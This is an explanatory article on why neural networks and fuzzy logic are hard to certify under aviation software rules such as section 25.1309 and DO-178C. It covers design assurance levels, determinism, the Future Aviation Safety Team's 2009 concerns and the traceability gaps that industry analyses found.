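# Certifying neural networks and fuzzy logic in safety-critical avionics

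## How aircraft software is approved, and what neural networks and fuzzy logic are

Avionics are the electronic systems of an aircraft, including flight controls, navigation, displays and warnings. Most of them run on software, which needs approval as part of the aircraft's certification. Certification is an aviation authority's formal finding that an aircraft, system or piece of equipment meets the airworthiness rules. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union.

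The approval method for aircraft software was developed for programs that people write line by line from written requirements, but a neural network learns its behaviour from example data. Fuzzy logic uses written rules, but their conditions can be partly true. Neither fits the method well, and the explanation starts with the safety rule behind it.

### The safety rule for large aeroplanes

Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness regulations covers nearly every system on a large aeroplane. The Federal Register (2024) published an amended version on 27 August 2024, and three days later the FAA issued guidance on it, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The guidance describes one means of compliance, a method the FAA accepts for showing that a rule is met, but an applicant may propose a different one.

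The rule covers failure conditions, which are states that result from one or more failures or errors and affect the aircraft or the people in or near it. Losing every airspeed display at once is an example. The applicant identifies these conditions, sorts them by severity and shows that each is rare enough for its severity class. Rarity is measured as the average probability per flight hour, which is the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours they will fly.

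| Failure class | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Crew can no longer be relied on to do its tasks fully, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | About 10⁻⁷ |
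| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

The applicant does not need to calculate anything for minor failure conditions. The limit for catastrophic conditions is approximate, and the FAA may accept a result up to three times that limit.

The last figure in the table is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years logs 90 million hours. A condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour has roughly a 9 per cent chance of happening at least once in that time. Regulators call such a condition "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects it to occur in the whole life of the aircraft type.

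The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition dates back to Concorde and rests on rough estimates. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Adding up every hazard to check the total against this limit proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the figure, reasoning that aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

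A second requirement for catastrophic conditions is that no single failure may cause one, regardless of probability. The designer has to assume that any one component can fail on any flight, and the aircraft must survive it. If experience shows that a condition can occur, the FAA will not accept that it is extremely improbable, even if its calculated probability is 10⁻⁹.

### From failure class to design assurance level

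Probabilities of this kind suit parts that wear out or break at a measurable rate. Software does not wear out or break, but a mistake in a program is there from the first flight and takes effect whenever the inputs reach it. The FAA therefore distinguishes failures from errors, which include mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. Engineers can look for errors in a simple system with exhaustive tests, but this is impossible in a complex system because there are too many states to test or because nobody can list them all. For complex systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors. The worse the consequences of an error would be, the more rigorous this work is.

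So the applicant has to show evidence of careful work, but does not have to measure a failure rate for the program. The figure of 10⁻⁹ applies to the failure condition, although Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, and others print it beside the highest software level in their summary tables.

Two companion documents from SAE International, an engineering standards body, assign a level of rigour to each failure class. ARP4761A covers the safety assessment, and ARP4754B, *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. The FAA circular that accepts the method, *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), still names the previous revision, ARP4754A.

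For each function of the aircraft, safety engineers ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly, and they classify the resulting failure conditions by severity. The most severe class sets the function's design assurance level (DAL): A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no safety effect. The developers then assign levels to the subsystems and to the individual pieces of hardware and software, which are called items in the standards. Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* notes that the current revision has an appendix on this step, with one level for a function and another for the item that carries it out.

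*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024), for example, describes ADIMA, an experimental function from the University of Stuttgart that uses neural networks to recognise what someone has connected to an avionics computer. It feeds the device a range of currents, reads the voltages and compares the curve with known ones. The devices in the trial were LED lamps.

Suppose that ADIMA serves the emergency lighting. If it recognises nothing at all, the lights stay dark, which the team classed as hazardous. If it takes some other device for an LED and drives it as one, it could start a fire, and that is catastrophic. Reporting a dead lamp as sound is major; reporting a sound lamp as dead only brings maintenance forward and is minor. The catastrophic case decides, and emergency lighting gets level A. The design also needs dissimilar, redundant parts, so that no one fault can put out all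 the lights. For ordinary cabin lighting the team assigned level D, because a total loss there has no safety effect while the emergency lights work. (The fire hazard would seem to apply to cabin lighting too, so level D presumably relies on something else in the design to rule it out.)

This analysis does not depend on how the system works internally. The FAA notes similarly that windshear warning software may be complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the warning. Engineers can classify the failures of a neural network in the same way as those of any other software. The difficulty starts at the next step, when the applicant has to show that the item itself is sufficiently free of errors for its level.

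### What DO-178C requires at each level

The usual way to show this for software is to follow DO-178C, called ED-12C in Europe, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011. It consists mainly of objectives, which are statements the applicant must show to be true. The level determines how many of them apply. In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Holloway counted 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 63 at C and 26 at D, though the usual figure for C is 62. Level E has no objectives.

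In *Explicate ’78*, written with FAA support, Holloway and Graydon (2018) worked out what each level of the standard adds.

| Level | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|
| D | High-level requirements agree with the system requirements and trace back to them. The finished program meets them on its target computer, with abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. Plans, version control and quality assurance are in place. |
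| C | In addition: detailed low-level requirements, a software architecture and source code all exist and pass review. The tests exercise every statement of the code. |
| B | In addition: the tests exercise both outcomes of every decision in the code. Many of the checks take place with independence. |
| A | In addition: more of the checks take place with independence, and the tests meet the strictest measure of structural coverage. |

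High-level requirements specify what the software must do. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. Structural coverage measures how much of the code's structure the requirement-based tests have exercised. Independence means that someone other than the author verifies a piece of work. Level B requires this, for example, when checking that the source code complies with the low-level requirements.

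The demands on the applicant increase most between levels D and C. At level D, the applicant shows that the program meets its high-level requirements, with little need to examine its internal workings. From level C upwards, each piece of code must also follow from a low-level requirement. Level D is therefore the natural place to try out software whose internal workings are hard to interpret.

DO-178C contains very little about safety itself. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the reasoning behind it as an argument from correctness, in which software is safe enough if the system requirements include everything that safety demands and the software meets those requirements. A separate safety assessment covers the first condition, and DO-178C assumes that its result is correct. If the requirements are wrong, a developer who follows the standard perfectly will correctly implement the wrong requirements.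 This makes the argument awkward to apply to a function that someone chose to train from data because nobody could write down its requirements in full.

They also found that for many objectives, neither the standard nor its supporting documents explain why meeting them is enough. An applicant may replace the suggested activities with others if the authority agrees. But a developer who wants to offer a new kind of evidence for a neural network must argue that it serves the same purpose as the old kind, and often no text explains that purpose.

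### Neural networks and fuzzy logic

An artificial neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is max(0, s), which leaves a positive sum s unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The nonlinear function is essential because without it, all the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

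A network with two such neurons is enough to show most of what matters for certification:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

Let x1 and x2 be the readings of two airspeed sensors. The first neuron has weights of 1 and −1, the second has weights of −1 and 1, the output adds their results with a weight of 1 each, and every bias is zero. If the sensors read 250 and 246 knots, h1 is 4, h2 is 0 and y is 4. If the sensors swap readings, h1 is 0, h2 is 4 and y is still 4. When they agree, y is 0. The network therefore computes the distance between the two readings, |x1 − x2|, and a warning could come on whenever y passes some limit. This calculation doesn't require a neural network, but the example is simple enough for a reader to check every step by hand.

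A person chose the weights in this example, but normally training finds them. In supervised learning, the form of training that matters most for avionics at present, developers collect examples with known correct answers and let an algorithm adjust the weights until the network's answers are close to the correct ones. To illustrate one step, suppose the first weight of the first neuron is still 0.9 instead of 1, and the example has readings of 5 and 3, with a correct answer of 2. The network computes h1 = 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 1.5 and h2 = 0, so y is 1.5, which is 0.5 too low. The algorithm then calculates the slope of the squared error with respect to the weight, which is 2 × (−0.5) × 5 = −5. Because the slope is negative, a larger weight would reduce the error. The algorithm raises the weight by a small fraction of the slope's size, say one hundredth, from 0.9 to 0.95. The network now outputs 1.75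 for the same example, which halves the error.

Training a practical network repeats this over thousands or millions of weights and many examples. Developers usually split their data into three sets: one to train the network, one to tune its settings and one to test the result (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, 2021). Training rarely arrives at the exact answer. If the weight in the example settled at 1.001, two sensors that both read 250 knots would appear to differ by a quarter of a knot.

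Fuzzy logic, which grew out of a 1965 paper by the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh, allows a statement to be true to a degree, rather than only true or false. For example, a gap of 4 knots between the readings of two airspeed sensors might count as "large" to the degree 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. An engineer chooses the curve, called a membership function, that assigns a degree to each gap. A fuzzy controller applies rules such as "if the gap is large, then trust the autopilot less" in proportion to these degrees and blends the results into a single command. People normally write the rules, although they may adjust the curves by trial or with data. *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* (Neogi, 2024), a NASA presentation to an FAA meeting, accordingly lists fuzzy logic with expert systems under rule-based methods, not under machine learning.

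### Frozen models, learning models and determinism

A frozen model is a trained network whose weights no longer change once it is installed in an aircraft, while a model that learns in operation keeps changing its parameters in flight. The FAA calls these "learned" and "learning" AI, respectively. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the agency intends to start by approving learned AI.

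If the flight computer itself had made the correction in the training step above, its answer to readings of 5 and 3 would have changed from 1.5 to 1.75. The second answer is better, but any test run before the correction tested a different function. In a study for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and Musliner trace the conflict between such changes and civil certification to a basic assumption of certification, that developers specify and verify a system's correct behaviour completely before it goes into operation.

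A frozen network meets at least the formal side of that assumption, because its behaviour no longer changes. It performs a fixed series of multiplications, additions and comparisons with fixed numbers, none of which depends on chance. The same input therefore always gives the same output, which engineers call determinism. Neural networks have a reputation for being non-deterministic, probably for two reasons. First, training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, but it ends before the network is installed. Second, many networks give their answer as a score, such as 0.93 for "runway", which looks like a probability but is still the result of fixed arithmetic. Bezzecchi and colleagues, two of whom work for helicopter makers and one for an avionics firm, describe such outputs as "neither random nor unpredictable".

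Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, so a flight computer's results may differ in the last digits from those of the machine that trained the network. If a processor varies the order, its results can differ between runs on the same input, so designers fix the order. Some networks keep a memory of earlier inputs, and the whole input history has to be the same for these to give the same output.

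Determinism also guarantees less than it may seem to. The network with the weight of 1.001 is deterministic, and it is wrong by the same quarter of a knot every time both sensors read 250. A controller that learns in flight can be deterministic too, because it will arrive at the same weights if it has the same starting point and the same history of inputs. But nobody knows in advance what inputs it will receive on a particular flight.

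## What the Future Aviation Safety Team raised in 2009

In July 2009 the Future Aviation Safety Team (FAST), a group of aviation professionals from Europe and North America, listed the certification of neural networks and fuzzy logic as an open issue. It did so in one line of a slide presentation summarising a 2004 study of airline crews' growing reliance on cockpit automation. AI was a side issue and came up mainly where the team considered aircraft with no crew on board.

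### How FAST looked for future hazards

FAST grew out of the JAA Safety Strategy Initiative (JSSI), which the Joint Aviation Authorities, an association of European regulators, launched in 1998. One part of the programme studied past accidents, while FAST, which began in 1999 as the Future Hazards Working Group, had to find hazards that nobody had identified yet. Accident records are little help with these. "No data are available at the moment a change occurs", the group wrote in JSSI's *Future Hazards Working Group Report* (2000). The group therefore looked for changes in aviation and asked what might go wrong because of them. The aviation journalist David Learmount called this mandate unprecedented, because the team had to judge the risks of changes before anyone had settled what the changes would be.

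The first members of the Future Aviation Safety Team (FAST) came from European regulators, the FAA, NASA, Airbus, Boeing and several other organisations. The group had moved to a newer European safety programme by the time of its *Generic Session #1* (2009), the first presentation in the series. FAST no longer has a formal remit, but NASA and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre support continued work by its former members.

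The main tool of the Future Aviation Safety Team (FAST) was a list of "areas of change", which had 145 entries in 2000. Each entry describes a change, and the hazards are analysed later. The team's *Generic Session #2* (2009) recounts that an expert panel ranked the list in three workshops in early 2001, comparing entries two at a time, and put "increasing reliance on flight deck automation" first. Crew associations were invited, but none took part. Several members of FAST were practising pilots, and the team later surveyed more than 190 other pilots. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004) named FAST as one of several groups that had identified this reliance as a risk.

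*Generic Session #3* (2009) describes how the Future Aviation Safety Team then studied automation. By then, its list had grown to 157 areas of change. Fifteen members voted on whether each area interacted with cockpit automation, and the team kept the 34 areas that received a yes from two-thirds of them. It used these interactions, a set of standard questions and brainstorming to collect almost 400 hazard items. The members graded each item by time frame and by severity, using a severity scale like that of section 25.1309, and voted on the most severe items until 21 hazards remained. *Aviation Safety Concerns for the Future* (2016), by team members Smith, Roelen and den Hertog, gives the starting number of hazard items as 286, possibly because the team had merged duplicates.

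Members then proposed 94 recommendations and scored each one:

score = importance × power × confidence

Importance, from 0 to 1, was the weight the team had given the hazard. Power, from 0 to 6, was how much the recommendation would have reduced the likelihood of a specific accident. Confidence, also from 0 to 6, was how sure the members were that the recommendation would work if implemented properly. For example, an importance of 0.8, a power of 4 and a confidence of 6 would multiply to a score of 19.2. The highest possible score was 36, and the highest any recommendation received was 23.8. The final list had 27 recommendations.

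These numbers are expert opinion and are less exact than they look. FAST called the power and confidence values ordinal, so a 6 ranks above a 3 but is not necessarily twice as much. Multiplying such values gives a rough ranking at best, so the difference between 15.3 and 15.2 is meaningless. The team did not score cost or the chance that an authority would approve the result.

### The two lines on AI

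The Future Aviation Safety Team (FAST) grouped its findings under four themes, the last of which was "Absence of human agent". To show what would be lost without a crew, FAST's *Generic Session #4* (2009) describes a crew member who walks back through the cabin and sees a mist of fuel trailing from the wing. A fully automatic aircraft would need sensors to detect the mist and a computer to work out what it means and what to do. FAST considered this kind of diagnosis and problem solving the biggest technical hurdle, and expected AI to address most of it.

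On the next slide, about software safety and security, the team raised two issues with AI. The first was that what a system learns "is not predictable and may not be shared with subsequent operators". The second reads, in full, "Certification issues with Artificial Intelligence (e.g. neural nets, fuzzy logic), etc."

FAST did not explain in the slides what the certification issues are. It named no rule that a neural network would break, no objective of the software standard that a fuzzy controller would fail to meet, and no case in which an authority had rejected either. The slides are a summary, and the team may have given more detail in its full report. The line is still evidence that a group that included regulators and manufacturers saw a problem.

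The concern about learning is easier to interpret. Suppose an aircraft's control software adapts to one airline's routes and loads for two years, and a second airline then buys the aircraft. The new pilots cannot know what the software has learned, and the aircraft may handle differently from others of the same type. ("Subsequent operators" could also mean the next crew, who would face much the same difficulty.) Frozen networks do not have this problem because every aircraft of the type keeps the same weights, so only FAST's unexplained line applies to them.

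In that line, FAST also grouped neural networks with fuzzy logic as if they raised the same issues. Elsewhere in the slides it wrote of "expert systems – in particular neural nets", which is confused, because expert systems, like most fuzzy controllers, work from written rules that a reviewer can read and disagree with. A trained network consists of weights, and reading them reveals almost nothing about what the network will do.

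Others had studied the subject before FAST. A CAA report on AI in aircraft, written when the British charter airline Air 2000 was still operating, includes the airline's views. It covers neural networks and fuzzy logic, and uses an aircraft's clearance above the ground to contrast fuzzy states with Boolean (true-or-false) ones. *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation* (Broderick, 1997) contains a guide for managers and a plan for verifying a neural flight controller. Broderick wanted to fit AI into the traditional software development process, so that engineers would come to consider it early in a project like any other standard technology.

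Broderick's goal assumes that the existing process can accommodate neural networks if the right steps are added. FAST's statement sounds less hopeful but doesn't contradict this, since a certification issue may be either a missing step or a basic conflict with the process. FAST didn't give enough detail to tell which.

### What FAST wanted done

The Future Aviation Safety Team (FAST) listed certification as an issue and also recommended developing neural networks, which it scored near the top of its list of recommendations. All the recommendations below are for the long term, and FAST also made the one on record-keeping for the medium term.

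| Recommendation | Addressed to | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Develop ways to merge, filter and diagnose sensor data, with neural networks in particular | Researchers, and separately manufacturers | 19.2 each |
| Develop technology to replace the crew's reasoning in new and urgent situations | Researchers | 15.3 |
| Develop new rules for aircraft and control centres without people in them | Regulators | 15.3 |
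| Keep lasting records of requirements, design details and assumptions | The whole industry, and separately manufacturers | 15.2 and 12.3 |

Only two of the 27 recommendations scored higher than 19.2, and both were about safety analysis across aircraft, ground systems and satellites. The 19.2 score reflects how much FAST thought neural networks could improve safety if they worked. FAST could consistently want the technology and doubt that anyone could certify it yet, but one would then expect a recommendation to close that gap. FAST made no recommendation to work out how to certify a neural network or a fuzzy controller. Its call for new rules comes closest, but that concerns the absence of crew and would not cover a network that advises two pilots.

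The recommendation on records is less obviously about AI, but FAST gave several slides to justifying it. Aircraft types stay in production and service far longer than their designers expect, so many of the people who knew why a system works as it does have left the industry before the last version enters service. The team wanted documents that preserve the "Know How, Know Why, Know Where". It cited a Boeing study suggesting that in 60 to 70 per cent of accidents the environment differed from what the designers had assumed. The working group's 2000 report contains a narrower claim, that about 70 per cent of *design-related* accidents follow from a change in the assumptions behind the design. This claim is more plausible and is enough to support the argument. The argument also applies to neural networks, because the examples in a training set reflect assumptions about traffic, weather and sensors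 that nobody may have written down.

FAST also expected authorities to demand that a fully automatic aircraft be at least as good as a piloted one, and feared that the many uncertainties would lead to "regulatory overkill". It gave automatic landing as an example. To get such a system approved, a manufacturer has to simulate conditions that the team considered unrealistically harsh, including crosswinds up to a limit of, say, 25 knots. In stronger crosswinds, the pilots have to land manually. According to FAST, flight tests had shown that the automatic system would have landed perfectly in those winds, while several manual landings had ended in significant mishaps.

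The team identified neither the tests nor the mishaps, and several bad landings are weak evidence without the number of good ones. But the example illustrates a valid point, that restricting automation reduces safety if the human alternative is worse. The limits in section 25.1309 do not obviously allow for this comparison. The probability of a catastrophic failure condition has to stay near 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, however often a pilot would have made the same mistake.

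### FAST's forecasts and what happened

FAST counted the time frames in the 2009 slides from 2004. "Future long" meant more than ten years from then, and the chart marks it as 2020. When the team wrote that fully automatic passenger flight was unlikely in less than 20 years, it may therefore have meant 2024, or 2029 if someone updated the text for the presentation. For large airliners, the forecast has held if the team meant 2024 and looks likely to hold if it meant 2029.

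FAST expected a gradual transition starting with a single pilot, but progress has been slower than it expected. Researchers working for EASA have examined whether large aeroplanes could fly with reduced crews, and one of the two concepts they considered still has two pilots on board, with one in control during the cruise. For cargo, FAST thought that "fairly autonomous" aeroplanes might be flying within twenty years. LMI's *Automated Air Cargo Operations* (2021) describes significant investment in automated cargo aircraft, from simplified ones that still need a pilot to fully autonomous ones, but this is weaker evidence for the forecast than a fleet in service would be. FAST also expected an integrated network of aircraft, air traffic control, airline centres and satellites by 2020, which was too early. Smith and colleagues still described the network as under development in 2016.

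The new rules are also unfinished. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) offers a common basis for discussing how to approve highly automated aircraft. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended reforms in its *Aviation autonomy final report summary* (2026) so that remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft can operate lawfully and as safely as crewed ones.

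Smith and colleagues also checked FAST's foresight by asking which areas of change had been relevant to each of 247 fatal accidents from 2004 to 2014. At least one area had been relevant to 178 of them (72 per cent), and reliance on automation had been relevant to 40. They concluded that the changes were "directly implicated" in most of the accidents, but their method can't show this, because a change could count as relevant without having caused or contributed to the accident. Some of the areas, such as the operation of low-cost airlines, are also so broad that they would fit many uneventful flights. None of the nine areas they assigned most often is specifically about AI, so the exercise doesn't test the line about neural networks and fuzzy logic.

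### Are AI outputs "non-deterministic"?

The team returned to AI in area of change 185, *Introduction of Non-Deterministic Approaches (NDA) and artificial intelligence (self learning) in aviation*, which it last updated in August 2017. This time it gave a reason for the certification problem: the "non-deterministic nature of AI outputs from integrated modular architectures", in which several functions share one computer. It also listed two other hazards: pilots may not understand the actions of AI avionics or their purpose, and the software may not be robust.

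The reason is wrong as a general statement about AI, because a frozen network is deterministic. FAST seems to have confused several meanings of "non-deterministic". One of its examples is air traffic management that allows for uncertainty about weather and aircraft positions, but a program can calculate with probabilities and still return the same answer every time. Another is Libratus, a poker program that beat leading human players in 2017 and, according to FAST, has a component to keep opponents from predicting it. That is useful in poker, but a designer has no reason to make an autopilot unpredictable.

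The claim fits self-learning systems better, and the entry's title does mention them. Even with those systems, the difficulty comes from the unknown history of inputs rather than from chance. The 2004 study raised the same concern about learning but used a different name for it.

Other details suggest that FAST did not consult the software standard when writing the entry. The entry cites DO-178B, which DO-178C had replaced six years earlier. It also defines robustness as proof that a failure in one partition of a shared computer cannot affect the others, but engineers call that partitioning. Robustness concerns how software copes with abnormal inputs and conditions, and a neural network can cope badly with them even when the partitioning works perfectly.

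Smith and colleagues came closer to the real difficulty a year before the update. They too wrote of "non-deterministic behaviour", but attributed it mainly to the vast number of permutations, which conventional verification methods cannot handle, and they called for radically better tools. A large number of permutations does not make behaviour random. A function with five 16-bit inputs has 2⁸⁰ possible input combinations, about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and a computer testing a million per second would need about 38 billion years to try them all. This applies to hand-written programs as well as neural networks. Developers of hand-written software manage without trying every combination because they can trace each piece of code to a requirement that explains why it is there.

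## Tracing a neural network from requirement to flight computer

Traceability means documented links, in both directions, between requirements, design, code and tests. In hand-written software, a link can be as simple as a comment above a function that contains only the number of the requirement behind it, an example given in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018). The comment proves nothing, but it makes an engineer think about why the code is there. Code without a requirement may be unnecessary or do something unwanted, and somebody probably forgot to implement a requirement that has no code.

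With a neural network, this chain breaks between the written requirements and the network itself. The later links, from the network to the program in the flight computer, are much stronger, although they need some new methods.

### Where the chain breaks

One conventional function is a warning that two airspeed sensors disagree. The system requirement is that the crew must learn of the disagreement. A high-level software requirement might be to set a flag when the readings differ by more than 10 knots for one second. The low-level requirements are to subtract the readings, drop the sign, compare the result with 10 and count the samples. A programmer writes a few lines of source code for each, and a compiler turns them into object code, the instructions that the processor runs. A reviewer can trace any of these lines back to the system requirement.

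One example is a function that finds the runway in a camera image during the approach. The system requirement might be to give the aircraft's position relative to the runway over the last three nautical miles. The high-level requirement might be to locate the four corners of the runway to within five pixels in at least 99 per cent of daylight images. Both are clear and testable, but to turn them into low-level requirements, somebody would have to define what a runway looks like in pixels. "A bright four-sided shape that narrows with distance" also describes a road, and it leaves out a runway under snow. Adding the painted stripes to the definition excludes runways with worn paint. Every correction needs further exceptions, and nobody has written a complete definition.

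Aravantinos and Diehl argue that this gap comes from the task, not from neural networks themselves. If engineers could break the task down into precise low-level requirements, they could program it by hand and would not need a network. This argument is convincing for vision but less so for networks that imitate an existing calculation. For example, Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a compact network that replaces a slower algorithm in a function that recommends cruising altitudes. The old algorithm can serve as a detailed reference for what the network should compute, although the individual weights remain unexplained.

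The source code doesn't show how the network meets its requirements, because it does little more than multiply, add and apply a simple function. The same code could find runways or cats, depending on the weights. In the two-neuron network that compares airspeeds, the requirement to compute a distance justifies the weights of 1 and −1. If training leaves the first weight at 1.001, no requirement explains the extra 0.001. A vision network can have millions of such weights. Software could link each weight to the training images that influenced it most, but Aravantinos and Diehl rejected this idea because nobody can interpret the role of a single neuron, so a reviewer would learn nothing from the links.

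### The network as a low-level requirement

Developers can keep the lower part of the traceability chain intact by treating the trained network itself as the low-level requirement. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) takes this idea from DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based software. A trained network is an unusually precise low-level requirement in the sense that it is fixed arithmetic, which a programmer can turn directly into code. The code then traces back to the network layer by layer.

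The whole problem then lies in the link between the network and the written high-level requirements. Dmitriev and his co-authors concluded that DO-178C's traceability objectives "are not achievable" there. This has no formal consequence at level D, because the objectives for low-level requirements start at level C, but the network is still just as hard to understand.

They also considered treating the weights as a parameter data item, DO-178C's term for a file, such as a configuration table, that changes how a program behaves without changing its code. The developer would have to verify all the behaviour the file produces. That is practical for a small table, but they judged it impossible for a large network.

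### What the gap analyses found

Two industry groups compared machine learning with the existing standards around 2020. The first was a project of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research cooperative at Texas A&M University, with members from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA, NASA and others. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) reported that developers may be unable to meet all the objectives of DO-178C and of DO-254, its counterpart for electronic hardware. It named those for low-level requirements, implementation, integration and verification. The main reason was that engineers can extract a network's weights and connections, but these do not describe its intended behaviour, so it may be impossible to trace the network back to its requirements.

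The second group, a joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, published its analysis as AIR6988 in the United States and ER-022 in Europe. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) covers the software, hardware and system standards, and the stated purpose of EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* is to find out how and why those standards "cannot be reliably used". The committee's later summary, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), identifies two central gaps: people cannot directly understand a trained model's design, and they cannot directly trace the low-level design that training produces to what the function needs.

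Neither group published a verdict on each objective. Dmitriev and his co-authors noted in 2022 that the SAE and EUROCAE analysis lacks detail at that level. A more specific list comes from a later case study, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, about a camera system that reads airport signs. The team compared it with 23 objectives that apply at level C and found these to be the difficult ones:

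| Objective | Result for the trained networks |
|---|---|
| Identify low-level requirements that come from no higher requirement, and report them to the safety engineers | Practically infeasible |
| Trace the low-level requirements to the high-level requirements | Not met, for the same reason |
| Show that the tests cover the low-level requirements | No relevant measure exists |
| Show that the tests exercise every statement of the code | Possible, but uninformative |

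The first row matters most for safety. Programmers often add details that no higher-level requirement mentions, such as a limit on how fast a value may change, and safety engineers need to know about these additions. A neural network may contain many of them, but nobody can list them.

The team reported meeting 14 of the 23 objectives directly and 4 by testing the network models instead of the finished program. It justified the other 5 through the system's architecture, in which two different networks read the same image and a monitor blocks the output if they disagree. The team's analysis supports this justification for only the four objectives in the table. For the fifth, which concerns how parts of the program pass data and control to each other, the team referred to conventional methods that it had not applied.

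This architecture limits the harm from a bad network but does not explain how either network works. It also depends on the two networks making different mistakes. The networks differed in structure, programming language and developer, and their training images came from different flight simulators. However, both sets of images had to meet the same data requirements, including the same three airports, so anything missing from those requirements could be missing from both. Luettig and colleagues point out that nobody has yet proved such networks can stay independent. The argument also relies on classifying each network as level D within a level C system. EASA may not accept that because, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it does not allow a network a lower level merely for being part of a larger system.

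### Requirements on the data, the model and the training record

The usual proposal, which EASA's guidance also follows, is to fill the gap with other requirements. For the runway function, a data requirement might call for labelled images from 50 airports, at distances from three nautical miles down to 300 metres, in rain and in sunshine. A model requirement might specify the network's type, size and minimum accuracy. The training record would list the data version, settings, random starting values and software used.

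Linking data to requirements is difficult because a requirement can be too broad to justify individual items of data. Aravantinos and Diehl give the example of a function that has to recognise obstacles in urban areas. Every picture in the data set is urban, so linking them all to that requirement does not justify any particular one. They proposed an additional document, the domain coverage model, which divides the domain into parts such as roundabouts and one-way streets. Engineers link each picture to a part. A part with too many pictures is probably too broad to be useful, and one with too few is probably too narrow.

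The sign-reading team did something similar with tags for the airport, weather, time of day, distance, height and sideways offset, and its software counted the images under each tag. Of 552 images, 228 were tagged as fair weather, 108 as rain, 96 as fog and only 48 as snow. These add up to 480, so 72 images apparently had no weather tag. The method is useful because a reviewer can find such a gap in a minute without knowing anything about neural networks.

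So a link to a data set can reveal something developers forgot, much as a requirement without code does, but it doesn't justify what the network does with the data. Suppose a developer trains two runway networks on the same images, with the same tags and settings but different random starting weights. One finds runways on wet days, and the other often mistakes a wet taxiway for the runway. Their links to the data are identical, so only tests can tell them apart. If the two programs were hand-written, a reviewer could check the code against the low-level requirement and see which one departs from it.

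An anonymous reviewer of Aravantinos and Diehl's paper, which a safety conference rejected in 2019, raised the same objection that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its high-level requirements. The AVSI project also concluded that, with the technology of the time, a training set was "not an adequate substitute for a specification", partly because nothing guarantees that it represents all possible inputs. Luettig and colleagues describe the data as the new layer of low-level requirements, but still see a gap between the requirements and what the system does.

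Developers usually arrive at a network by trial and error, so Aravantinos and Diehl suggested tracing the engineers' decisions by linking each version to the previous one and to a score that shows the improvement. They admitted that a developer could cheat by submitting only the last version and claiming that the first attempt had succeeded. But even an honest training record shows very little about how the network behaves. If a change raises accuracy from 97 to 98 per cent, the record shows why the developer kept it, but not what the network does wrong in the remaining 2 per cent of cases.

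The record is still useful because it lets engineers reproduce the network, confirm that the approved version is the one on the aircraft and look for the cause of an error after an incident. Whether this counts as traceability depends on what the traceability is for. An accident investigator mainly needs to know where the network came from, which a good record shows. A certifier also needs evidence that the network will behave correctly in untested situations, and the links to data and training provide very little.

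### Unintended function

An unintended function is behaviour that no requirement specifies. In hand-written software, it is usually in an identifiable piece of code, such as a debugging mode that someone forgot to remove, and engineers find it because that code has no link to a requirement. In a neural network, it has no separate location, because the same weights that recognise runways may also respond to something irrelevant.

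Suppose that every training image comes from an aircraft already lined up for landing. The runway is always near the middle of the picture, so training may produce a network that tends to identify any long shape in the middle as the runway. The network would pass every test with similar images, but during an approach from an angle it might mistake a road for the runway. No requirement calls for this behaviour, but reviewers could not find it in any single line of code or weight.

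The AVSI report illustrates the danger with a story about a military network that was meant to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones but learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. The report presents this as fact, although its source is titled *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. A network could plausibly fail this way whether or not the story is true, but the story should not count as evidence of how often such failures happen.

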